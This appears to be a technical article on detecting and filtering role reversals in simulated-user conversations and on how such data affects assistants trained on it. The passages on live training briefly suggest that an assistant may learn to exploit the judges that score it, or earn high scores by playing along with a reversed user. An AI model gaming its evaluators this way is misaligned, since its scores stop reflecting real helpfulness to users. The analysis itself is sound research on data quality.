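In 88.8% of the conversations that had both, the interruption came first. Das and colleagues suspect that the assistant's reply confuses the simulated user, and one of their examples fits this well. The simulated user, an accountant, tells an actor to enter some expenses into the accounting software. The actor only promises to do it. In message 7, the accountant apologises for an error and asks the actor to repeat the last instruction. The actor repeats it, and in message 9 the accountant writes "Solution:" and promises to enter the expenses.

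The marker rule places this reversal at message 9, but it begins at message 7, when the accountant asks for an instruction instead of giving one. If a developer cut the conversation just before message 9, the last assistant turn in the training set would repeat the user's own instruction. Cutting before message 7 isn't much better, because in every earlier reply the assistant promises to fetch or enter something, which a language model in a chat can't do.

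In another example, a social media manager asks a zoologist for three guest speakers, then sends the zoologist's whole list back word for word, including the phrase "Based on my expertise". The zoologist moves on to the next part of the task and the manager resumes giving instructions, so a reversal can last a single turn. A program could have found this reversal without any markers by comparing the user turn with the reply before it.

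All the reversals that Das and colleagues found were on the user's side, whereas Li and colleagues described CAMEL's reversals as starting with the assistant. CAMEL's stopping rule probably explains the difference, because it ends a conversation as soon as the assistant gives an instruction. If so, the 2.94% is only what remained after the rule was applied, and the models' tendency to swap roles was considerably higher.

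Reversals were rare in the first six messages. Conversations with a reversal averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 for the whole dataset. Some of that difference is expected, because a longer conversation has more chances for one to occur. An average conversation of 14.4 messages has about seven user turns, so reversals in 2.94% of conversations correspond to reversals in roughly 0.4% of user turns.

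The rate also differed by up to ten times between occupations, such as web developer and accountant. Das and colleagues found that conversation length didn't account for this. Checking only a few personas could therefore give a badly wrong estimate for the whole dataset.

### PersonaForge's length alarm

Most datasets have no markers to search for. In PersonaForge, Lv and colleagues look for suspiciously long user messages. Their simulated users give work to an agent, and in a typical role reversal the user does the work itself, for example by writing the report it was supposed to ask for. Their program flags any user message over 1,500 characters, then checks whether it looks like pasted code, which real users often send. In post-processing, it truncates conversations with role reversals.

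| Threshold | Sessions flagged | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 characters | 12% | May discard genuine long messages |
| 1,500 characters | 7% | The chosen setting |
| 2,000 characters | 3% | Lets borderline reversals through |

They chose 1,500 because 99.2% of real users' follow-up messages are shorter, but the chance of at least one longer message grows with the length of the session. The conversations that Lv and colleagues kept average 9.3 user turns, or 8.3 follow-ups. If real people wrote sessions of that length, and long messages occurred independently, then $1 - 0.992^{8.3}$, or 6.4%, of their sessions would contain a message over the limit. The alarm flagged a similar share of the simulated sessions, 7%.

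The comparison is rough. The code check exempts some long messages, and in real use they probably come from a minority of people, which would lower the 6.4%. PersonaForge also prompts its simulated users to be brief, so a long message from one of them is more suspicious than one from a person. Still, the 7% counts alarms and shouldn't be quoted as PersonaForge's rate of role reversal.

The length alarm also misses short reversals. The faulty message in the nurse's conversation, which gives tips and offers a sleep schedule, is 166 characters long. Most reversals in ordinary chat are probably short too, so the alarm is better suited to datasets where the user hands over large pieces of work.

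Lv and colleagues report how much each stage of their quality control removed:

| Stage | When it runs | Removed or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent personas | Before generation | 12% |
| Requests that are too simple | Before generation | 8% |
| Role reversal | During generation | 7% |
| Loops and repetitive exchanges | After generation | 4% |

They estimate that about 74% survives all four stages, although multiplying the four retention rates gives 72%. They also describe this as discarding one in four generated sessions, which overstates the waste. The first two checks happen before a session is generated, so they use almost no resources. The last two would remove about 11% of finished sessions if every flagged session were discarded.

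### Cutting at template tokens

Shayegani and colleagues generated user turns by letting Llama-3-8B-Instruct continue after the template's user marker. Sometimes the model continued past the user's message into the assistant's, writing the end-of-turn marker and the assistant header. They cut such messages at the first template token and kept the text before it, which is reasonable because that text is often a complete, ordinary user turn.

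They were stricter about other faults, and discarded the whole conversation if a user turn was meaningless or sounded like the assistant. Their examples include the refusal "I cannot provide information" and stray Czech words such as "průběhu" in an English conversation.

They also lowered the probability of the token "assistant" while the model wrote user turns, and report that this helped a great deal in keeping it in role. The fix is easy for anyone who runs an open-weight model. As a side effect, the simulated users will seldom mention that they work as a dental assistant, or complain about the assistant they are talking to.

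### UltraChat 200k

A well-known dataset may have been cleaned without being checked for mixed-up roles. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) first trained a model on all 1.47 million UltraChat dialogues. The model often got capital letters wrong, and it prefaced answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car.

They traced both habits to the data. About 5% of the dataset had grammatical errors, which they fixed with rules that restore normal capitalisation. They then applied several filters that favoured helpful answers and removed the unwanted phrases. About 200,000 dialogues remained, 14% of the original. Developers call this set UltraChat 200k.

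The filters they describe check what the assistant writes. They mention no check on whether the simulated user stays in its role, even though Ding and colleagues had reported role exchange while building UltraChat. Discarding 86% of the dialogues must have removed some with reversed roles by chance, but nothing in the filters they describe would specifically reject a reversed dialogue with fluent, helpful replies.

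Training a model and then reading its answers is a good way to find faults that nobody thought to look for. It works best for faults in the assistant's turns, because the model imitates those directly. Loss masking keeps the model from imitating faulty user turns, so role reversal in those turns shows up only indirectly, in replies that accept the reversed roles.

### The order of work

The cheapest checks should come first, so that the expensive ones have less to read.

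1. Format checks confirm that the labels alternate, no message is empty, and no special tokens appear in the text. The program should record crashes and timeouts separately, as *PersonaChatBench* does, so that a network failure doesn't look like a problem with the simulated user.
2. Rules look for service phrases, text copied from the last reply or the simulator's prompt, role names followed by a colon, and unusually long messages. Apart from exact matches with the simulator's prompt, a hit should send the conversation to the judge instead of deleting it.
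3. An LLM judge reads every remaining conversation, including those that passed all the rules. Eight exchanges at 200 tokens per message come to 3,200 tokens, so 10,000 conversations require 32 million tokens of reading.
4. People label a random sample to measure how well the first three steps worked.

The wording of the judge's instructions matters a good deal. Wang and colleagues' judge gives one score for whether a message sounds like a real user, and lowers it for role reversal, service language, excessive formality, unnecessary structure and wordiness. That is fine for ranking simulators. As a filter it would be a poor choice, because a low score could mean a reversed role or merely a formal user. A judge for filtering should answer narrower questions, for example:

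```
Judge only the messages labelled USER. For each one, report:

  problem:   whose problem is it about? (user / assistant / unclear)
  function:  ask, inform, react, instruct, or advise?
  leak:      does it recite a description of the user,
             or mention hidden instructions?
  evidence:  the exact words that decided the answer

Ignore pasted text and any role-play the user has asked for.
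Ignore tone, length, politeness and spelling.
```

The program flags a message if the problem belongs to the assistant or if there is a leak. The evidence field lets a person check a flag in a few seconds without rereading the whole conversation.

### Regenerating, cutting and discarding

It is best to catch a faulty user turn before the assistant sees it, while no later turns depend on it and the program can request another. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a system for testing whether models keep to an assigned role, uses a monitor model to check that each user turn is grounded in the scenario and pursues the user's goal before delivering it. If a turn fails, the program requests a new version up to three times, then ends the conversation if none passes.

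Suppose a monitor like this catches 90% of faulty turns and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. If 2% of user turns are faulty, it rejects 6.7% of drafts, and about 0.2% of the turns it accepts are faulty. Over eight exchanges, this reduces the share of conversations with a fault from 15% to 1.7% and requires a few extra calls. A monitor with the same error rates would be much more wasteful on finished conversations, because a 5% chance of a false alarm on each of eight user turns would flag a third of the clean ones.

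The same numbers are a reason to give up after a few attempts. If rejections were random, three in a row would happen about once in 3,300 turns. When it happens more often, the cause is probably in the conversation itself. An earlier reply may already have confused the roles, in which case further drafts won't help.

Once a conversation is complete, replacing a single user turn no longer works, because the next reply answers the old version. The developer has to end the conversation just before the faulty turn or discard the whole conversation.

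| What has happened | What to do |
|---|---|
| The program catches a faulty turn before the assistant replies | Regenerate it, up to three times |
| A new user turn contains a template token after a usable message | Keep the text before the token |
| A fault turns up in a finished conversation | Cut before the first sign of confusion and keep the earlier exchanges |
| The fault is in the opening message | Discard everything |
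| The replies before the fault are also poor | Discard everything |
| The conversation ends with thanks and a polite reply | Delete both messages |

With a 2% fault rate per exchange, a spoiled conversation of eight exchanges has on average 3.4 good exchanges before its first fault, so cutting 1,500 such conversations at that point saves about 5,100 of their 12,000 exchanges. Cutting saves more if reversals tend to come late, as they did in CAMEL. The program can also restart the generation loop from the cut, which takes less compute than generating a new conversation.

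If a trial batch has many faults, though, the developer should improve the simulator before building a better filter. *ToolSandbox* found that its simulated user followed instructions better when the prompt called the agent "User B", another user, instead of asking the model to reverse its usual role. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* reports that models kept to the user's role better with the ordinary label swap, although Gemma 3, an open model from Google, already kept to it without the swap. These observations are informal, but each method takes minutes to try. Cutting the fault rate from 2% to 1% per user turn reduces the share of eight-exchange conversations with a fault from 15% to 8% before any filtering.

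### What a filter removes and what it leaves

Two numbers describe a filter. Its recall $r$ is the share of faulty conversations that it removes, and its false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of clean conversations that it removes by mistake. For $N$ conversations, of which $F$ are faulty,

$$\text{removed} = rF + f(N-F), \qquad \text{faulty share afterwards} = \frac{(1-r)F}{N - \text{removed}}.$$

Take 10,000 conversations with 1,500 faulty ones, and a filter with 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 5% per conversation.

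| | Faulty | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 1,500 | 8,500 | 10,000 |
| Removed | 1,350 | 425 | 1,775 |
| Left | 150 | 8,075 | 8,225 |

The filter removes 1,775 conversations. Of the 8,225 that remain, 150 (1.8%) are faulty. About one in four of the removed conversations was clean. For most purposes, the lower share of faulty conversations is worth that loss, since simulated conversations are easy to replace.

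When faults are rare, a larger share of the same filter's deletions are mistakes. At CAMEL's rate of 2.94%, 10,000 conversations would contain 294 faulty ones. The filter would remove 265 of those and 485 clean conversations, so nearly two-thirds of the conversations it deleted would be clean. With no faults at all, every deletion is a mistake. This is roughly what happened with SPASM's judge, since annotators rejected all its flags on the conversations that used the projection.

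A different kind of check can help catch conversations that the first filter misses, while running the same filter again will mostly miss the same ones. For example, a judge that looks only at whose problem is being discussed will make different mistakes from a rule that looks only for copied text.

### Measuring the filter with a human sample

In practice nobody knows $r$ and $f$ in advance. A developer can estimate both by drawing 600 conversations at random before filtering and having people label each one faulty or clean. The readers shouldn't see the filter's verdicts until they have finished. If the filter from the example were at work, the results might look like this:

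| | Filter flagged it | Filter passed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers found a fault | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Readers found none | 26 | 484 | 510 |

Recall is 90% (81 of 90), with a 95% interval of about 82% to 95%. The false-alarm rate is 5.1% (26 of 510), with a 95% interval of 3.5% to 7.4%. The recall interval is wide because the sample contains only 90 faulty conversations.

Checking only the flagged conversations, a common shortcut, shows how many flags are right but can't reveal the nine conversations that the filter missed.

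Recall is hard to measure when faults are rare. At CAMEL's rate, a sample of 600 would contain about 18 faulty conversations. If the filter caught 16, its true recall could be anywhere from 67% to 97%. A developer can provoke faults deliberately instead of reading thousands of clean conversations to find them. GPT-4o usually failed the quiz test that Naous and colleagues designed, so a few hundred exchanges from that test would supply plenty of role reversals to try the filter on, though all of one kind.

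Readers also need to be asked specifically about roles. For *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), people inspected 2,345 simulated user turns from 500 conversations. They found that 98.6% of the 2,317 turns meant to convey a piece of the task did so properly, and that all 2,345 responded appropriately to the assistant's last message. These results are for the messages delivered after the simulator's own recovery mechanisms had run, and neither question was about roles. If a simulated user says "Would you like me to draw up a sleep schedule?" in a conversation about sleep, it has taken the assistant's role, but a reader asked only whether the message fits the context could easily pass it.

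### Genuine users that a filter deletes

Real people do many of the things in the table of faults. Gul and colleagues found that many WildChat users paste whole conversation histories or worked examples into their first message, often to get around the site's restrictions. They removed any conversation whose opening contained "User:", "Assistant:", "System:" or "Bot:". The rule made sense for training a user model, but it would also delete a conversation in which someone pastes in a chat with a customer-service bot and asks how to get a refund.

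One user had added many stories to WildChat about characters from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*. To remove them, Gul and colleagues dropped every conversation that mentioned Natsuki, Sayori, Monika or Yuri. This rule also removes unrelated conversations, such as a request for help with an email to a colleague named Monika.

Rules meant to control a simulator can be just as imprecise when used to filter finished data. UserLM's guardrails on first words and message length, which *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* reused, would remove ordinary user messages such as "I can't sleep in the daytime" and a plain "yes".

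An AI-text detector can't replace a role check either. Pangram responds to writing style and gave scores near zero to openings written by prompted assistant models, so it would reject nearly every conversation with a prompted user, even if the user stayed in role.

Before permanently deleting any conversations, a developer should compare removal rates across personas, subjects, languages and conversation lengths. If the filter removes 10% of conversations overall but 40% of those with teachers, someone should read a few dozen of the teachers' conversations. Teachers explain things and give instructions even when asking for help, and a judge may well misclassify this as role reversal. If the flags are correct, the simulated user has trouble playing teachers, and the developer can change the prompt and generate replacements. Long conversations need the same attention because they have more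 turns in which the roles can get mixed up, and discarding them whole will reduce the average length of the conversations left in the dataset.

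## What the conversations do to the assistant trained on them

Careful prompts, stopping rules and filters are only worth the effort if they lead to a better assistant. The first projects tested their assistants mainly on single questions, so their results provide little evidence about the simulated users and none about the cleaning.

### Early results

Ding and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta, on UltraChat to make UltraLLaMA. ChatGPT then rated, from 1 to 10, its answers to the questions in an existing benchmark and 300 more that GPT-4 had written. UltraLLaMA averaged 9.02, compared with 8.96 for Vicuna, which was fine-tuned from the same base model on ChatGPT conversations that real people had shared.

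A gap of 0.06 is too small to mean much. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.95 for UltraLLaMA and 0.72 for Vicuna, so with 300 questions the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.07. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model can recognise false claims, both scored 54%.

ChatGPT also wrote UltraChat, and it may score answers that sound like its own higher. That probably inflates UltraLLaMA's lead over models trained on human-written answers. It matters less for the comparison with Vicuna, whose training replies also came from ChatGPT.

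CAMEL's result is even further removed from conversation because it measures programming. Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on their data, and the resulting CAMEL-7B solved 14.0% of the 164 short Python problems in HumanEval, compared with 10.5% for the original model. The gain is about six problems. The original was a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions, and CAMEL's data included many programming conversations, so ordinary programming questions with good answers might have helped just as much. Neither team trained a second assistant on an uncleaned version of the same conversations.

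### Four simulated users and one assistant

Suh and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a much more informative experiment in 2026. They trained the same assistant against four simulated users and kept the judges, the scoring instructions and the training method the same. All four simulated users ran on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

- a prompted user that wrote its own opening requests
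- the same prompted user with real openings from WildChat
- a prompted user with real openings and a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient person
- a trained user model with real openings

The assistant was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model. It learned by reinforcement learning with a method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. For each opening, the assistant held five conversations with the simulated user, and the judges gave each conversation a score $r_i$. In its standard form, GRPO then calculates

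$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_5)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_5)}.$$

Training makes the assistant's words in conversation $i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Each run used about 100,000 simulated conversations and took three days on eight A100 graphics cards.

All five conversations in a group had the same persona. If the personas had differed, a conversation with an impatient user might have scored lower than the others even if the assistant had done equally well.

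### What people preferred

In the final test, 283 people each worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement for at least five exchanges. Two anonymous assistants answered every message side by side. The participant chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from there. A tie counts as half a win in the table.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against the prompted user, over the initial assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
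| Trained against the trained user model, over the initial assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained against the trained user model, over trained against the prompted user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Participants detected no improvement in the assistant trained on 100,000 conversations with a prompted user. They often found it stiff and thought it used too many bullet points. They described the assistant trained with the trained user model as more personal and attentive to context, though some thought it wrote too much.

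However, the prompted user in this test wrote its own openings, while the trained user model started from real ones, so part of the 57.3% could come from the openings. Suh and colleagues didn't test the two stronger prompted users on people, but they did include them in an automated test that helps separate the effect of the openings from the effect of the user model.

### WildBench and the value of real openings

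WildBench consists of 1,024 difficult real conversations from WildChat. The assistant reads each one up to the last user turn and writes only the next reply. Three LLM judges, none of which was used in the training, check the reply against a list of about 11 requirements for that conversation.

| Training | Win rate over the initial assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (the initial assistant) | – | 51.1% |
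| Prompted user, own openings | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Prompted user, real openings | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Prompted user, real openings and personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Trained user model, real openings | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Real openings improve the assistant. Of the two assistants trained with prompted users without personas, the one whose simulated user had real openings won 55.2% of direct comparisons, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. The trained user model adds a further advantage, since its assistant won 60.0% of comparisons against the assistant from the prompted user with the same real openings. The flaw in the human study therefore probably doesn't explain the whole result.

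The evidence for personas is weaker. Suh and colleagues report that personas improve the assistant, but adding them to real openings produced a win rate of only 51.0%, again with a margin of 2.8 points. The researchers used only a handful, so a more varied set might do better.

The trained user model's advantage was largest in creative writing, role-playing and editing, where the assistant trained on its conversations met 10 to 13 percentage points more of the requirements than the one trained on the weakest prompted user's. There was no significant difference in maths or programming. A simulated user can help an assistant practise finding out what someone wants, but it can't teach a small model much maths. The same pattern held when the team repeated the experiment with an even smaller assistant.

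### Larger simulators

The team tested whether a bigger model plays a better user by replacing the model behind the best prompted user with newer ones and by training user models of three sizes.

| Simulated user | Win rate over the initial assistant |
|---|---|
| Prompted, Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 61.3% |
| Prompted, Qwen3, 14 billion | 60.0% |
| Prompted, Qwen3, 32 billion | 63.3% |
| Trained user model, 7 billion | 67.9% |
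| Trained user model, 14 billion | 68.4% |
| Trained user model, 32 billion | 75.0% |

Using a larger model as the prompted user helps the assistant slightly. In a direct comparison of assistants trained with the two Qwen3 versions, the one from the larger version won 53.3% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. Suh and colleagues' conclusion that size doesn't help prompted users is therefore slightly too strong. For trained user models, most of the gain from size came between 14 and 32 billion parameters.

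The team also found that simulators tended to produce better assistants when their messages resembled real users' messages in length and meaning, and when they ended conversations at about the right time. Matching real users' capitalisation or average word length made no visible difference, so developers needn't spend long on either.

### Testing with a different simulated user

Many projects train an assistant with one simulated user and then report how well it does with that same user. The next table shows why this is misleading. It gives the judges' average scores for four of the assistants, rescaled to 0–100.

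| Simulated user in the test | Initial assistant | Prompted user, own openings | Prompted user, real openings and personas | Trained user model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, own openings | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Prompted, real openings and personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Trained user model | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second trained user model | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

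The second trained user model was trained on later WildChat conversations and was not used in training any of the assistants. The trained assistants all look equally good when tested with the simplest prompted user, but they are almost ten points apart when tested with this model.

Even this test can overstate the gain. The assistant trained with the simplest prompted user gained 20 points with its own simulator and 12 with the second trained user model, yet people didn't prefer it to the initial assistant. The same judges scored this test and the training conversations, so the assistant may partly have learned what those judges score highly. Testing with a different simulated user is a good way to rank assistants, but the size of the gain may not carry over to people.

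### What carries over to fixed datasets

These results come from live training, and none of Suh and colleagues' runs used a fixed set of simulated conversations, so the 58.1% shouldn't be taken as a forecast for one. The choice of simulated user could matter less in a fixed dataset, because the replies usually come from another model, and a strong model may give useful answers even to an unrealistic user. The assistant also can't learn to exploit the habits of a simulated user it never talks to.

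The lesson about coverage should apply here too, because in both cases the simulated user determines which situations the assistant practises. If every user in the dataset is cooperative and clear, none of the replies will show how to handle an uncooperative or unclear user.

In a more direct test of fixed data, the team cut off real WildChat conversations after a user turn and had the assistant write only the next reply, which the judges scored. This method needs no simulated user. On WildBench, the resulting assistant beat the initial one 67.9% of the time, matched the one from the trained user model, and won 57.9% of the time against the one from the best prompted user. WildBench has the same format, which gives the method an advantage, and in full simulated conversations the assistant from the trained user model scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. Still, a developer who already has suitable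 real logs should try this method before building a simulator.

Fine-tuning on fixed conversations can also damage other abilities, and in *TurnWise* it damaged instruction following and knowledge. *TurnWise* suggests this happened because fine-tuning depends heavily on the quality of the model that writes the replies. Preference training only needs one reply to be better than the other, which may be why it caused so little damage.

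### PersonaForge's fine-tuned agents

Lv and colleagues report the most detailed results for a fixed dataset. They fine-tuned two models on about 6,300 PersonaForge conversations and tested them on their own benchmark, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the user and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. Qwen3.5-27B gained 4.1 points. MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi's own model, gained 15.7 points, from 60.4 to 76.1, probably in part because it started from a lower score.

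Training also made MiMo-V2-Flash's output 57% longer, and LLM judges often favour long answers. When Lv and colleagues adjusted for length, 8.7 of the 15.7 points remained, so the gain is real, but the unadjusted figure may overstate it.

They also trained Qwen3.5-27B on other data of similar size.

| Training data | Change in overall score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaForge | +4.1 | +1.9 to +6.4 |
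| PersonaForge with personas sampled before the request | +1.2 | −1.6 to +4.2 |
| Replayed real logs | −0.6 | – |
| APIGen-MT, multi-turn tool use | −2.7 | −6.0 to +0.7 |
| ToolACE, single requests for tools | −5.5 | −9.4 to −1.6 |

The version in the second row went through the same quality control, but its simulated users got their profiles differently. This suggests that the improvement comes from more than copying a capable agent's replies.

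The replay result favors simulated users over real ones, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the real users' messages were fixed in advance and couldn't respond to what the new assistant wrote. For example, a user in the original log might have written "no, the other file" after a mistake that the new assistant never made. The result mainly shows that user turns should fit the replies before them. TurnWise's independently written turns avoid this problem because each one makes sense by itself.

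The gains carry over to other benchmarks, though not all are fully independent. On held-out tasks from CLAW-EVAL, the framework on which the team built its own benchmark, MiMo-V2-Flash gained 10.1 points and Qwen3.5-27B gained 1.4. The cleanest test is the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which scores 800 tasks by fixed rules rather than with an LLM judge. A version of Qwen3.5-27B trained on the same data using LoRA, a method that takes less compute, rose from 63.0% to 65.3%, or about 18 more tasks.

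When GPT-5.5 replaced Claude Opus 4.6 as the simulated user on the team's own benchmark, task completion held up, but the fine-tuned models' response quality and choice of tools worsened relative to the original models. Lv and colleagues stress that the overall ranking didn't change. Still, the Berkeley experiment had the same weakness, as part of its gain depended on who played the user in the test.

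### How a masked turn can still do harm

Masking keeps a faulty user turn out of the loss, but the turn can still do harm because the assistant is trained on a reply that the generating model wrote to fit it. The turn also stays in the history for every later exchange, so the assistant is trained to continue a conversation that no real user would have.

The damage depends largely on the assistant's reply. In the example from the first section, the simulated nurse offers to draw up a sleep schedule for the assistant. Here are three invented replies.

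| Reply | What training on it encourages |
|---|---|
| "Yes please, I finish at seven." | Accepting help and inventing a job |
| "Great plan! Consistency is so important." | Praising advice instead of giving any |
| "I can draw one up for you. When does your shift end?" | Staying in role after an odd message |

The last reply is good training data, even though the user turn before it is faulty. A filter that discards every conversation with a reversed user turn will lose some examples like this.

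Real users rarely offer a chatbot a sleep schedule, so the bad habit may seldom show. It is most likely to appear when an ordinary message resembles such an offer. If a nurse writes, "my sister says earplugs or a fan can help", the assistant should discuss the advice, but one trained on reversed conversations might thank her and promise to try it. A general benchmark would probably contain few messages like this and could miss the problem.

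The amount of bad text may also be small. If 2% of user turns are faulty, each faulty turn draws one bad reply of 10 tokens, and a normal reply has 200 tokens, only about 0.1% of the counted tokens are bad. The share grows if the roles stay swapped, because every later reply may then be wrong too.

In live training, a reversal can also count against the assistant's good replies. Suppose four conversations in a group score 8, and the fifth scores 3 because the simulated user began giving advice. The formula gives the first four an $A_i$ of 0.5 and the fifth an $A_i$ of −2. Training then discourages every reply in the fifth conversation, including a good one about the dark room that came before the reversal. Using the same persona throughout the group doesn't prevent this, because the simulated user may reverse roles in only one of the five conversations. If the judges miss the reversal, the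 assistant may instead earn a high score for playing along.

### Training on the user's words as well

Without the mask, the loss also includes $-\log p_\theta(u_t \mid h_t)$ for each user turn $u_t$, where $h_t$ is the conversation before it. The model is then also trained to imitate the nurse's faulty message, along with any needless thanks or copied instructions in other conversations.

Chat software normally stops the model at the end of its own turn, so users would rarely see these imitations unless the model failed to produce its end marker and went on to write the user's next message. A subtler risk is that the two roles become less distinct. The model uses the same parameters for both and relies on the template's markers to tell them apart, which becomes harder if advice and offers of help often follow the user's marker.

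Even good user turns take up part of the training if they count toward the loss. In the nurse's original conversation, her messages would add 40 tokens to the assistant's 90, so nearly a third of the loss would train the model to write like a tired nurse. Ding and colleagues computed the loss only on the assistant's replies and report no version trained on both roles. These effects are predictions from the formula, and none of the studies described here measured them.

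### Whether cleaning improves the assistant

None of these studies isolates the effect of removing conversations with mixed-up roles. Lv and colleagues applied their role-reversal check to all the PersonaForge data and reported no training run without it. Ding and colleagues filtered UltraChat before training. When Tunstall and colleagues cut UltraChat to 200,000 dialogues, they changed both its size and its content.

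Das and colleagues come closest to a controlled test, but they ran it on instruction data and list no fine-tuning experiment for simulated dialogues. They took sets of 10,000 examples and made half the answers wrong, such as by changing "True" to "False" or replacing a number. Llama 2 performed worse after training on the corrupted version of one human-written set, Supernatural Instructions, than after training on the original.

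This confirms that bad answers do harm in large numbers. It doesn't establish how much harm a reversed user turn does, since the corruption left the requests unchanged and affected half the examples, while the same team found role reversals in about 3% of the conversations in CAMEL's data.

There is also weak evidence that a simulated user can be quite faulty and still useful. In Gul and colleagues' later test, Suh and colleagues' trained user model passed the quality check, which covers copying, repetition and role switches, in only 55.5% of conversations. Yet people preferred the assistant trained with this simulated user. Its fault rate during training may have been lower, because Suh and colleagues supplied real openings and resampled repeated messages. Its realism may also have made up for harm that cleaning would have prevented.

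### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test needs datasets that differ only in their faults. Deleting bad conversations doesn't produce such datasets, because it removes long conversations and certain personas more often than others.

The developer could instead start with several thousand conversations in which the simulated user's side contains a faulty turn. For each one, the program keeps everything before that turn, generates a sound replacement, and continues from there. People check both versions. Each pair shares the same opening, intent and persona, and the developer can use the pairs to build four training sets with equal numbers of assistant tokens.

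| Training set | Conversations with a faulty user turn | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 0% | Provides the baseline |
| Realistic | 15% | Measures the harm at a plausible fault rate |
| Heavy | 50% | Makes even a weak effect visible |
| Filtered | Whatever an automatic filter leaves of the realistic set, topped up with new conversations that pass the same filter | Measures how much of the harm filtering prevents |

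The same base model should train on each set both with and without user turns masked, using at least three random seeds for each condition. With three seeds, that makes 24 fine-tuning runs, which is feasible with a small model.

The tests should include ordinary requests, long conversations with a simulated user that wasn't used to generate the data, and messages in which a real user passes on advice or explains something. People should compare at least the repaired and heavy versions.

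The effect at a realistic fault rate may be hard to detect. With WildBench's 1,024 conversations, the margin of error was about 2.7 points, and reducing it to one point would take roughly 7,500 conversations. It therefore makes sense to start with the heavy set. If an assistant trained on it is no worse than one trained on the repaired set, even on the messages that pass on advice, a developer has little reason to build an elaborate filter to remove a few per cent of faulty turns.
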